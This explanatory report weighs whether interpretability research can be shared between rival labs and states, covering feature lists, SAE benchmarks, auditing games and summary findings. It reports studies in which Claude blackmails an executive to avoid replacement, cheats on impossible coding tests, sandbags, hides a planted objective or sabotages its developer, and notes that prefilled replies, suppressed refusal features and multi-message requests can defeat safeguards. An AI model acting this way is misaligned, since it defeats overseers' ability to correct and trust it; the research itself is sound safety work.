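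Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs couldn't store a token after a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. It makes three versions of the input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them as

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries and each SSM is a state space model. In the exercise above, the shift SSM remembers the previous token. When the layer reads "2", the previous token is "a", so the inner multiplication lets "2" through to the diagonal SSM, which stores it. When "a" comes round again, the multiplication by $Q$ releases the "2".

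H3 closed most of the gap with Transformers on real text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than a Transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. Interpretability contributed less to the hybrid's result than it appears to, because the older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8 when Fu and colleagues gave it two attention layers as well. Adding attention to both designs cut H3's lead from 3.0 points to 0.2.

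*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the recall exercises, made them harder and used them to guide the design of a new layer, Hyena. The layer alternates filters as long as the whole text with multiplications that depend on the input. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a Transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the layer ran 100 times faster than highly optimised attention.

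Neither layer became a standard part of leading language models, but researchers kept looking for more efficient attention and kept using the tests. Kimi K3 mostly uses a more efficient layer called Kimi Delta Attention, with full attention in about every fourth layer, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. *MDN* (2026), which proposes a competing design, describes Kimi Delta Attention as specifically optimised for associative recall. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (November 2026) still used a version of the recall exercise as its first test. With 128 pairs to remember, its new layer scored 90%, while Mamba-2, an established state space design, scored 49% and a Transformer scored 99%.

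So an American interpretability paper from 2022 could plausibly have influenced the design of a leading Chinese model in 2026, though how much is less clear. Associative recall was already a known exercise, and researchers had been working for years on attention that needs less compute. They would also have noticed eventually that their models couldn't retrieve a name from an earlier page. Olsson and colleagues' work probably made the weakness easier to find and gave people more reason to care about it. That might have saved the field some months, but nobody has measured it.

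The explanation of what attention does well served, in effect, as a specification for its replacement. A check for leakage wouldn't have caught this, because a two-layer Transformer is enough to show an induction head.

### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, and its long discussion contain most of the arguments on both sides. The post predicts that H3 itself won't matter much, but treats the case as evidence that most good interpretability research shouldn't be published. It also accepts that secrecy would have very serious drawbacks.

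The argument for secrecy is that researchers who understand a network well enough to correct its goals probably also understand it well enough to make it more efficient or more capable. One participant in the discussion adds that capabilities are an easier problem than alignment (making a model's goals match what people want) and that far more people work on them, so even a discovery equally useful for both will mostly help capabilities. On this view, interpretability's poor record so far is little comfort, because tools that are now too weak to help with either purpose might help with both once they improve.

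Another participant points out that the number of people on each side doesn't settle which side benefits more. A single workable way to align models could be extremely valuable if hardly any exist, while another way to make them more capable may add very little if there are already many.

The case for publishing rests partly on the historical record. Papers have credited interpretability with capability gains, but one writer replied that, as far as they knew, none of those gains had survived in state-of-the-art models. Another argument is that current interpretability is a long way from being dangerous, and that barriers to sharing would damage a field where researchers still have a great deal to learn.

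Some of the more recent evidence favours secrecy. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field by listing improvements it has produced, including H3 and better vision models. He sees no comparable success in safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. If Potts is right, interpretability has so far done more for capabilities than for safety. But his list is generous, because he counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. A ban on publishing SAEs or circuit maps wouldn't stop that work.

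*Qwen-Scope* offers a more direct test, because the Qwen team tried to use features to build better models. They first tried strengthening features to produce better answers for the model to learn from. This didn't work well, because it couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent. They had more success with bad examples. During reinforcement learning, they strengthened features linked to repetition so that one answer in each group got stuck in a loop, and the model learned to avoid such answers. Endless repetition fell much faster than with ordinary training.

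The side effects were mixed. On school mathematics questions in several languages, models trained this way scored 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points higher than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, possibly because fewer of their answers got stuck in loops. On a test of following instructions, all three models scored slightly lower than before reinforcement learning. The Qwen team conclude that the method doesn't improve general capability in every area.

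Features also helped with safety training. The team looked for safety-related features that their existing training examples never activated, and wrote new examples to activate them. Trained on 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary safety examples, the model correctly refused or answered 77.75% of test requests. With 8,000 ordinary examples the figure was 71.75%, and it took 120,000 to reach 78.75%. This reduction in training data is useful, and arguably a clearer success than the gains in capability.

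Openness has also improved the research. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders can break up geometric structure in a model. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show what looks like a set of lookup tables. Anyone relying on one company's graphs could easily have mistaken the lookup tables for the whole explanation. Comparing methods on open models is a good way to find such errors.

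In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, interpretability has had modest effects on both capabilities and alignment, and these effects depend heavily on the task. That doesn't support the strong claim that it helps both about equally. The claim that none of the gains last is also harder to defend now that a model as capable as Kimi K3 uses layers designed with associative recall in mind. The argument for secrecy is mainly about tools that don't exist yet, so we can't refute it with evidence from today's weak tools.

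For now, it seems better to publish methods and tools by default, and to take extra care with results that explain why an architecture or a stage of training works well or badly, because those are the most likely to suggest a better design. The finding that reinforcement learning makes poor use of some layers is an obvious one to review more closely.

### Scoring the category

Tools for open models and new findings about how models work deserve separate scores. The scores below are judgements based on the cases above.

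| Question | Tools and feature dictionaries | New findings about architecture or training |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Low | Low |
| Capability transfer | Medium | Medium |
| Could it weaken safeguards? | Medium | Low |
| Counterfactual gain from what leaks | Low | Low |
| Counterfactual gain from what transfers | Low | Medium |
| Competitive risk | Low | Medium |

The tools score medium for capability transfer because the Qwen team's experiments show a plausible route to somewhat better models. Their competitive risk is still low, since Alibaba can already make such tools and anyone can download Google's. A smaller institute with few chips would gain more from downloading them, but it would mostly gain the ability to study models far behind the frontier.

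The safeguards score is medium because someone who holds an open model's weights could use features to suppress its refusals. They could get the same result by retraining the model, so the added danger is limited. McDougall and colleagues list finding new jailbreaks among the uses they hope for. If a jailbreak found this way also worked on private models, the score would rise to high, because an attacker would only need to send text. Whether it would work on them depends on how similar the models are internally.

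A new finding can pose a medium competitive risk even when it comes entirely from a tiny open model, because a capable rival could probably make the same discovery, but perhaps not for several months. Someone who expects rivals to make it within weeks would rate the risk low. Labs in Beijing and San Francisco can read a published finding on the same day, so a developer needs to consider what a rival would gain before publishing it.

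## Can a list of safety-relevant features be shared?

A list of safety-relevant features consists mostly of words, even when the model it describes is private. Each entry names a concept, such as deception, flattery of the user, awareness of being tested or knowledge of weapons. A useful entry also defines the concept and gives a way to recognise it, usually example sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature.

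*Position* (2025), a paper on the best uses of sparse autoencoders, distinguishes concepts from features. Lists of safety-relevant features often blur the two. A concept is a characteristic that a text may or may not have, such as deception, so any lab can look for it in its own model. Feature 25,989,927, which responds to people fooling others, exists only in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

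### Three published examples

An appendix by Templeton and colleagues lists about 90 features of Claude 3 Sonnet in 11 categories, from power-seeking to politics. Each has a one-line description, usually written by Claude. One covers "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath", another smallpox, and another a computer game about an AI that makes paperclips. Readers can also see passages on which the features are active. These come from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, rather than Anthropic's own training data. Each feature has an identification number, but Anthropic didn't publish the feature's vector, the list of numbers that gives its direction.

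Templeton and colleagues weren't surprised that these features exist, because varied training text includes traitors and killer robots. They were more interested in when the features become active. When they asked Claude questions about itself, such as "What's going on in your head?", the most active features included ones for ghosts and souls, for an AI becoming self-aware, and for people who say they are fine and don't mean it. They warned against reading much into this, since a feature for emotions might be active while a model explains that it has none. Still, this result is specific to Claude in a way that the list of concepts isn't.

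In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or its direct synonyms. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed directions that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral dialogues.

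The study prints all 171 words, the 100 story topics and the prompts, so another lab could build equivalent vectors for its own model. Anthropic withheld its own vectors. The study gives the main layer only as "about two-thirds of the way through the model", which doesn't reveal how many layers the model has. But it includes extracts from Anthropic's internal tests and Claude's training.

Google held back much less for Gemma 3, since it released the vectors along with everything else. One feature of the 27-billion-parameter chat model seems to respond to refusals. Its Neuronpedia page shows two proposed labels, the tokens the feature promotes and how often it is active (0.014% of the time). The page draws on 238,145 excerpts from two public collections of conversations. Google hasn't released a similar list for its private Gemini models.

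### One entry at four levels of detail

Claude 3 Sonnet's list includes a feature for biding one's time, which covers lying low or pretending to be something else until the right moment. Suppose a developer found this feature in its own private model and wanted to tell a lab in a rival state about it. The test sentences in this example are invented.

| Level | What the other lab receives | What it learns about the developer's model |
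|---|---|---|
| Name | "Biding time" | Only that the developer thought the concept worth listing |
| Definition and invented test sentences | The definition, a sentence that should activate the feature ("For six years she laughed at the general's jokes and counted his guards") and one that shouldn't ("He waited for the frost to pass before planting") | Almost nothing more |
| The developer's own examples | Passages from its test records or training data on which the feature was most active | How the model behaves, how the developer tests it or what it was trained on |
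| Vector | Several thousand numbers for one layer | The width of the model's activations, at least |

The second level is the most useful for what it gives away, because the recipient can apply it without anything from the sender's model. Templeton and colleagues often searched for features in a similar way, by running several texts that shared a concept, keeping the features active on all of them, and discarding any also active on contrasting texts. The sentence about frost would rule out features that respond to any kind of waiting. A good entry would also include a sentence about hiding something without waiting.

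Two or three sentences may be too few, though. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where changing a dictionary feature had altered Claude's behaviour, tried to get the same effect with a direction calculated from a few examples, and succeeded in two. Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200 stories per emotion, which is a much firmer basis. A developer could therefore send the prompt that generates the test sentences, which would be more useful than a handful of sentences without revealing any more.

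Leakage clearly starts at the third level. The training extracts in the emotion study show Claude numbering a list in a document by operating the software's menus, trying to make someone the moderator of a chat channel, and repeatedly counting the words in a puzzle until it declares an "ABSOLUTELY FINAL ANSWER". A rival can learn from these what kinds of task Anthropic used in training. They probably gave away little, since Anthropic had already advertised Claude's ability to operate a computer, but extracts from training for an unannounced skill would reveal more.

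Real examples can come from public text instead of the developer's own data. Templeton and colleagues took this approach, which avoids most of the leakage. Their text didn't include conversations in the format that Claude uses, so they caution that it may give a poor picture of features that matter mainly in chat.

At the fourth level, sharing a vector of 8,192 numbers would reveal the width of the model's activations, which is a strong clue to the model's size. The rival would have little other use for a single vector, because one wouldn't ordinarily work in the rival's own model.

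### Signals and safeguards

Even if a list gives only the names of features, a rival may try to work out why the lab chose them. This is hard to do with the list for Claude 3 Sonnet because it is so broad. Nobody could reasonably conclude from its 14 entries on weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks that Claude knew how to build a weapon. A short list is more revealing. If a lab circulated only five concepts and one of them was "faking a failed experiment to avoid being replaced", most readers would assume that one of its models had done this.

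The words in the emotion study are harmless, but how Sofroniew and colleagues connect them to behaviour is sensitive. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant and discovers that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. A developer that shared only the word "desperate" would hide these results, but also the main reason for another lab to care about the word. Publishing the connection probably did Anthropic little harm, because earlier research had found that models from every developer tested would sometimes resort to blackmail in similar situations.

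Developers in either country could reveal less about their own concerns by taking their entries from published research. The two sides could also write a list together before either examined its own models. Both approaches would make the list less useful, because each side would learn less about which concepts worried the other, and so about where to look first.

Knowing how a model represents a safeguard can also help someone remove it, as earlier research cited by Sofroniew and colleagues shows. It seems sensible to share only the names of entries about refusals and other safeguards, even if the other entries include definitions and test sentences.

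### Would a shared vocabulary help both countries?

The best argument for sharing the list is that a feature's name can point researchers to something they wouldn't have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed that it had. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they set this feature to twice its highest observed strength, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. They say they might not have predicted that this feature would matter. Another lab could look for a similar feature after reading only its name.

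The "desperate" vector may be just as useful. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Claude cheated to pass the tests about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. In one cheating run they describe, Claude's written reasoning showed no obvious sign of desperation, so someone who read only the text would have missed it. A Chinese lab whose coding models cheat has as much reason to check for this as an American one.

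Shared definitions would also make results easier to compare. If a lab in Beijing reports that its model is often aware of being tested, a lab in San Francisco needs to know whether the model suspects a test or exams only came up in the conversation. Some concepts already recur across models. Sarcastic praise appears on Claude 3 Sonnet's list and among the Gemma 2 features in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which studies how narrow training on bad examples can make a model misbehave more widely. GPT-5 defined the Gemma 2 feature as commentary that uses exaggerated praise or feigned agreement to mock something.

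Language is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features respond to the same concept in several languages. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the five tokens that the "surprised" vector promotes most is 震, a Chinese character found in words for shock.

Agreeing on what counts as safety may be harder. Claude 3 Sonnet's list includes American exceptionalism and criticism of each of the two main US parties, which a Chinese lab would have little reason to put on its own. *SAFER* (2025) shows how such judgements can enter a list unnoticed. It looked for features that differed most between preferred and rejected answers in a set of safety examples, asked GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept only those with the top score of 5. Another country's model might well have given the top score to different ones. A joint list could start with concepts that both governments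 would plainly worry about, such as deception and biological weapons, and leave political content to each side.

### Can anyone trust the labels?

A shared list would do little good if its labels were wrong, and there is good reason to doubt them. Templeton and colleagues call one Claude feature "Treacherous turns", a phrase from debates about AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to rebel. Their appendix describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". The passages that activate it include complaints about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. An official who saw only the first label could easily misjudge Claude.

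Labels for the Gemma 3 refusal feature also differ. The label from one model was being unable and unwilling to fulfil requests, and the label from another was standard safety wording, especially the word "safe" in a stock sentence. The tokens the feature promotes most include "BLUE" and "Santos", which don't obviously fit either label. The dictionary may also be flawed. Barez and colleagues note that, without proper constraints in training, features may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. Absorption happens when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, so a feature labelled "deception" might not activate on certain kinds of lie.

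Even an accurate word can be ambiguous. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotions and those of the other person in the conversation, so "afraid" has at least two vectors. They also trained a classifier to detect characters' emotions even when the characters didn't show them. On held-out examples of five kinds of dialogue, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, and the researchers decided not to rely on it.

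Other labels are better supported. Neuronpedia lists labels from three different models for one of Gemma 2's features, and all three describe deception or misrepresentation. Their agreement is some evidence that the label is right, though the same misleading passages could have led all three models to the same wrong label.

These problems are worse for a list of features than for a list of concepts. A lab that receives a definition of deception and a prompt for generating test sentences can check which features respond in its own model, so it doesn't need to trust anyone else's labels. It still has to find out what those features do. The forum post *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* describes an attempt to make an open model less aware of being tested. The post points out that if the change also affects other behaviour, the experiment no longer shows how the model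 would act when it believes the situation is real.

Unreliable labels are most dangerous when someone uses them as reassurance. If one government told another that its model's deception feature had stayed inactive throughout testing, the second would learn very little.

### Scores for words, examples and vectors

The scores below are judgements. Those in the first column are for a broad list with invented test sentences, and those in the third are for a few vectors rather than a whole dictionary.

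| Question | Names and definitions | The developer's own examples | A few vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Capability transfer | Low | Medium | Low |
| Could it weaken safeguards? | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Counterfactual gain from what leaks | Low | High | High |
| Counterfactual gain from what transfers | Low | Medium | Low |
| Competitive risk | Low | Medium | Medium |

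The developer's own examples score medium for capability transfer because a rival could get ideas for training tasks from extracts of the developer's training. With enough extracts, the rival could reconstruct part of the training programme, and the leakage score would rise to high.

The leakage rating for names and definitions would rise to medium if the list were short and its entries unusually specific. The rival would also gain more, because it would learn about incidents that nobody outside the developer knew of. Before sending a list, a developer could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the model's test results to guess from the list what went wrong. If the guesses are good, the list needs more entries or vaguer ones.

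## Are evaluation protocols, failed methods and summary findings safe to share?

A lab with a list of safety-relevant features knows what to look for in its own model, but not whether its tools can find it. Evaluation protocols help the lab check this, reports of failed methods can stop it relying on tools that don't work, and aggregate findings give it figures to compare with its own. Most of these outputs give away little. The main exceptions are tests of dangerous abilities, failures that expose a gap in a working safeguard, and figures that let a reader calculate something the developer meant to keep private.

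### Testing the tool or testing the model

Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier to share than protocols, but by evaluations they mean tests of what a model can do, including its chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. Most interpretability protocols instead test a tool, for example by checking whether an SAE or a probe can find something that researchers already know is there.

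SAEs are hard to test because nobody knows which features a real model uses. *SAEBench* therefore combines eight indirect measures of quality, in four groups.

- Reconstruction. Researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's version of them and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.
- Concept detection. One test picks the features most closely linked to a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well they classify texts. Another looks for absorption of general features by specific ones.
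- Interpretability. A language model labels a feature, then uses the label to predict which new passages will activate it.
- Disentanglement. Four tests check whether separate concepts have separate features. In one, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French. In another, they train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then remove the features for gender to see whether the confusion goes away.

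The reconstruction score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss when researchers set the activation to zero. With invented losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the score is (2.5 − 12) / (2.0 − 12) = 0.95, so the SAE preserves 95% of what the activation contributed.

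*SAEBench* applied the measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly using two small open models. The Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns broad and narrow concepts together, did slightly worse than its competitors on reconstruction but much better on disentanglement. A lab that looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it. Any lab can run the same tests on its own SAEs without sharing the results.

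Because the benchmark is public, other people can also find its faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, checks six of its measures and recommends dropping two, including the one about profession and gender. When the test removed 500 features at a time, scores on both fell as the SAEs received more training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

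Chanin also compared four SAE designs that differed in a single setting, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the designs more reliably than chance, and four of those seven were simple measures of reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different design won in each round of training. A lab that used these scores to choose between similar designs may well have chosen by luck. The most reliable measure used 113 sets of examples, compared with five in the original version, so Chanin sees larger test sets as a way to improve the others. Labs in Beijing and London can both enlarge their test sets without describing their own models to anyone.

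### The auditing game

An auditing game tests both the tools and the people or AI agents who use them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

The objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and can have odd biases. A reward model might, for instance, prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They followed the original's three stages:

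1. They trained it on invented documents that described 52 such biases.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited the biases, leaving out five of them as a test.
3. They trained it to conceal what it was doing.

The finished model added film recommendations and needless decimal places to its answers, and almost never revealed why. It also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than just a set of habits.

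Questioning the model failed to expose the objective. But the researchers then examined the model with an SAE made for the ordinary version of Llama, and found a feature that was active where the model exploited several biases. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and they don't know whether an auditor who hadn't been told the objective would have noticed it.

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the original game to AI agents, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning.

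*AuditBench* provides many more auditing games. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 14 hidden behaviours into Llama, each in four ways, to make 56 models. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team released the models and their training data, along with versions based on Alibaba's Qwen3, so American and Chinese researchers can each run the games on a model from their own country.

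The results were less encouraging for interpretability. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% when a second model wrote varied passages of text for the target to continue. SAEs helped little overall. They were useful for one behaviour, scepticism about laws regulating AI, which the agent found in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without. With either of two prompting tools, however, it found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Adding an "honesty" direction to the model's activations cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the agent investigated faults that the model falsely claimed to have.

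It is unclear why interpretability tools mattered so much in the original game and so little in *AuditBench*. One possible reason is that the original auditors had an SAE trained with the target model's own data, while *AuditBench* used a standard SAE for ordinary Llama. If so, the protocol is easy to share but works best with an SAE made for the model under investigation, which a developer would be much more reluctant to hand over.

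Planted behaviours may also be a poor substitute for real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours may not succeed on behaviours that arise naturally. Some planted behaviours are also weak. In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported testing 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and do so much more often than ordinary Qwen3. Only seven passed. Comparisons that use the other six could count it as a tool's failure when it misses a behaviour the model barely shows.

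### Elicitation, and tests that become targets

Evaluators often want to know the most a model can do, so they use prompts, extra software or further training to bring out its full ability. This is called elicitation, and it is the main way an evaluation could help a rival build a stronger system.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations trained some models to underperform on purpose in tests. Further training on a single correct answer restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't underperforming on purpose. The evaluators counted this as a false alarm, but a developer would see an improved model.

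That recipe isn't worth keeping secret, since every capable lab knows how to train a model on examples, and part of the gain may have come from the model learning the test's answer format. A developer's best recipe for getting a model to find software flaws, with prompts and tools refined over months, would be far more useful to a rival. It could also help criminals who had access to the model.

This objection hardly applies to *SAEBench*, because scoring an SAE doesn't make the underlying model better at anything. It applies a little more to auditing games, whose prompts bring out behaviour that a model conceals. One common technique is to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, which can also get round a refusal. Many commercial products don't let users do this, so it mostly helps people who run the model themselves. Someone could also use the training recipes to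 build a model that conceals its faults. The auditing agent did worse with nine of 12 tools than with chat alone on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained most thoroughly to resist questioning.

Publishing a test also lets people optimize for it. If researchers adjust SAEs to do well on a noisy score, they waste effort and may trust a poor tool, but no model becomes stronger. The risk is greater for audits. If the United States and China agreed to examine each other's models using a published protocol, a developer could train an unsafe model to pass. Even honest researchers run into a mild version of this problem. Anthropic developed its auditing agents on the same game it used to test them, and cautions that the results may be unrepresentative.

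The two sides could reduce this problem by sharing the method and keeping the prompts secret until the examination. Before its auditors get access to a private model, each country could use *AuditBench* to show that they can find planted behaviours.

### A method that lost to a simple probe

The best-known negative result in interpretability comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting that a user intends harm. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model.

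They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. The harmful test prompts included jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues expected a detector built from a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation and so has more opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns. The SAE detector handled them worse. The score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

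| Detector | Prompts like those in training | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Clearly worse than the linear probe | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Noticeably worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Almost the same as on the activation | About 0.04 to 0.05 lower than on the activation |

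The last row suggests that the SAE discards some information the detector needs. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the right features or whether "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the concepts the model uses.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the dataset. A feature for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe look more robust than it otherwise would have.

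Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could do this kind of investigation too. In a forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly getting promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative for comparison. Smith and colleagues mention one contrary result, in which Anthropic's researchers found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology.

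Google's team responded by making SAE research a lower priority, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring behaviour that nobody had predicted. A probe can't do this because someone has to choose its concept first. Later that year, Google released Gemma Scope 2, which includes a huge collection of SAEs. Since then, SAEs have done little for the agents in *AuditBench* and did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, but the Qwen team found uses for them in training. SAEs seem disappointing for detecting known problems, but the evidence against using them to look for unknown ones is weaker.

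### Does a failed method save a rival effort?

Sharing a failed method probably saves a rival time. A lab that reads Smith and colleagues' results can start with linear probes and skip several months of work on SAE-based detectors. Reports of failure may even save more time than reports of success, because researchers have less incentive to publish them, so the rival is less likely to find the same information elsewhere.

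The competitive value of a shared result depends on where the saved effort would have gone. A better detector of harmful requests doesn't make a model more capable, so saving a lab work on one gives it almost no direct help with capabilities. The lab could reassign its researchers to capabilities work, but the same is true of anything that saves it time. A failed attempt to improve training is more valuable to a competitor. The Qwen team, for example, reported that strengthening features didn't produce better answers for a model to learn from. A competitor with the same idea could skip that experiment and use the computing power for something more promising.

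Reporting a failed method may not save a rival work, because a failure is easy to overinterpret. Smith and colleagues say that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, and that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones. A rival that gave up on SAEs after reading their post might have missed the uses that the Qwen team later found. A rival might also suspect that the report was meant to mislead it, but it can check by repeating the experiment if the model is open.

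Failures on private models are harder to check, and they reveal more. Suppose Northlake, the invented company with the private coding model, tells a lab abroad that its detector of harmful requests works well on Gemma but, on Northlake's own model, misses requests that users split across several messages. Anyone who reads this learns how to get a harmful request past the detector and needs only a customer account to try it. Even a vaguer statement, such as "our probes stopped working on the new model", would suggest that the new model differs from the old one in an important way.

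Northlake could avoid most of this by fixing the detector before reporting the problem, or by reproducing the failure on an open model and describing only that version. The other lab would still learn that splitting a request can defeat a detector, which is what it needs to check on its own systems.

### What do summary findings reveal?

Rival states already exchange aggregate findings about AI through international reports. Bucknall and colleagues note that 30 countries, including the United States and China, produced the interim version of the first such report in 2024. They consider this kind of joint review a fairly low-risk form of cooperation, although political pressure could distort it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated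 someone to its advisory panel. These reports compile existing evidence, so a government that reads one learns more about the field but little new about any one company's model.

System cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, are more specific. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic audited it for problems such as hidden goals and excessive flattery. One of Anthropic's AI agents found several behaviours that the company then described in the Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tended to drift into. A rival could have discovered this tendency by talking to Claude for long enough.

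Findings from inside a model are different, because only the developer can make them. No customer could have measured how often Claude registers that it is being tested but does not say so. Anthropic's estimate is useful for safety because a lab whose own model does this just as often should be cautious about its test results.

Averages can leave out the evidence that matters most for safety. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations, with a summary and average scores for each model. A human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours, but had to read individual conversations to do so.

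The summaries and averages exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had openly said in some conversations that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, yet their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless versions, which also misbehaved fairly often in less serious ways. These tests examined the models' behaviour rather than their activations, but an average over activations could hide a rare event just as easily. A government that receives only an average from a rival's developer shouldn't find it very reassuring.

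The text around a summary figure can reveal more than the figure does. To explain why sabotage would matter, Treutlein and colleagues mention that Anthropic uses Claude to generate training data, write research code and monitor other AI agents, and that one version of Claude has internal knowledge of the company. None of this is surprising for a leading lab in 2026, but a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have missed it.

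### One experiment, two ways to report it

Some figures are dangerous because of what a reader can calculate from them. Suppose Northlake trains two SAEs on its private model and wants to tell a lab abroad that larger SAEs work better. It could report only that quadrupling the number of features cut the reconstruction error by a fifth, which would reveal almost nothing about the model.

Northlake's researchers might prefer to send a graph of error against computing power, because it would help the other lab plan its experiments. Suppose they plot these two points and state in the caption that each SAE was trained on 1 billion tokens.

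| Features in the SAE | Total computing power (operations) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.04 × 10²¹ | 30% |
| 4 million | 1.76 × 10²¹ | 24% |

The total covers both running Northlake's model to collect its activations and training the SAE on them. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about 6. An SAE with $m$ features, reading activations of $d$ numbers, has about $2dm$ parameters. If Northlake's model has $N$ parameters and the SAE trains on $T$ tokens, the total is therefore

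$$C = T\,(2N + 12\,dm)$$

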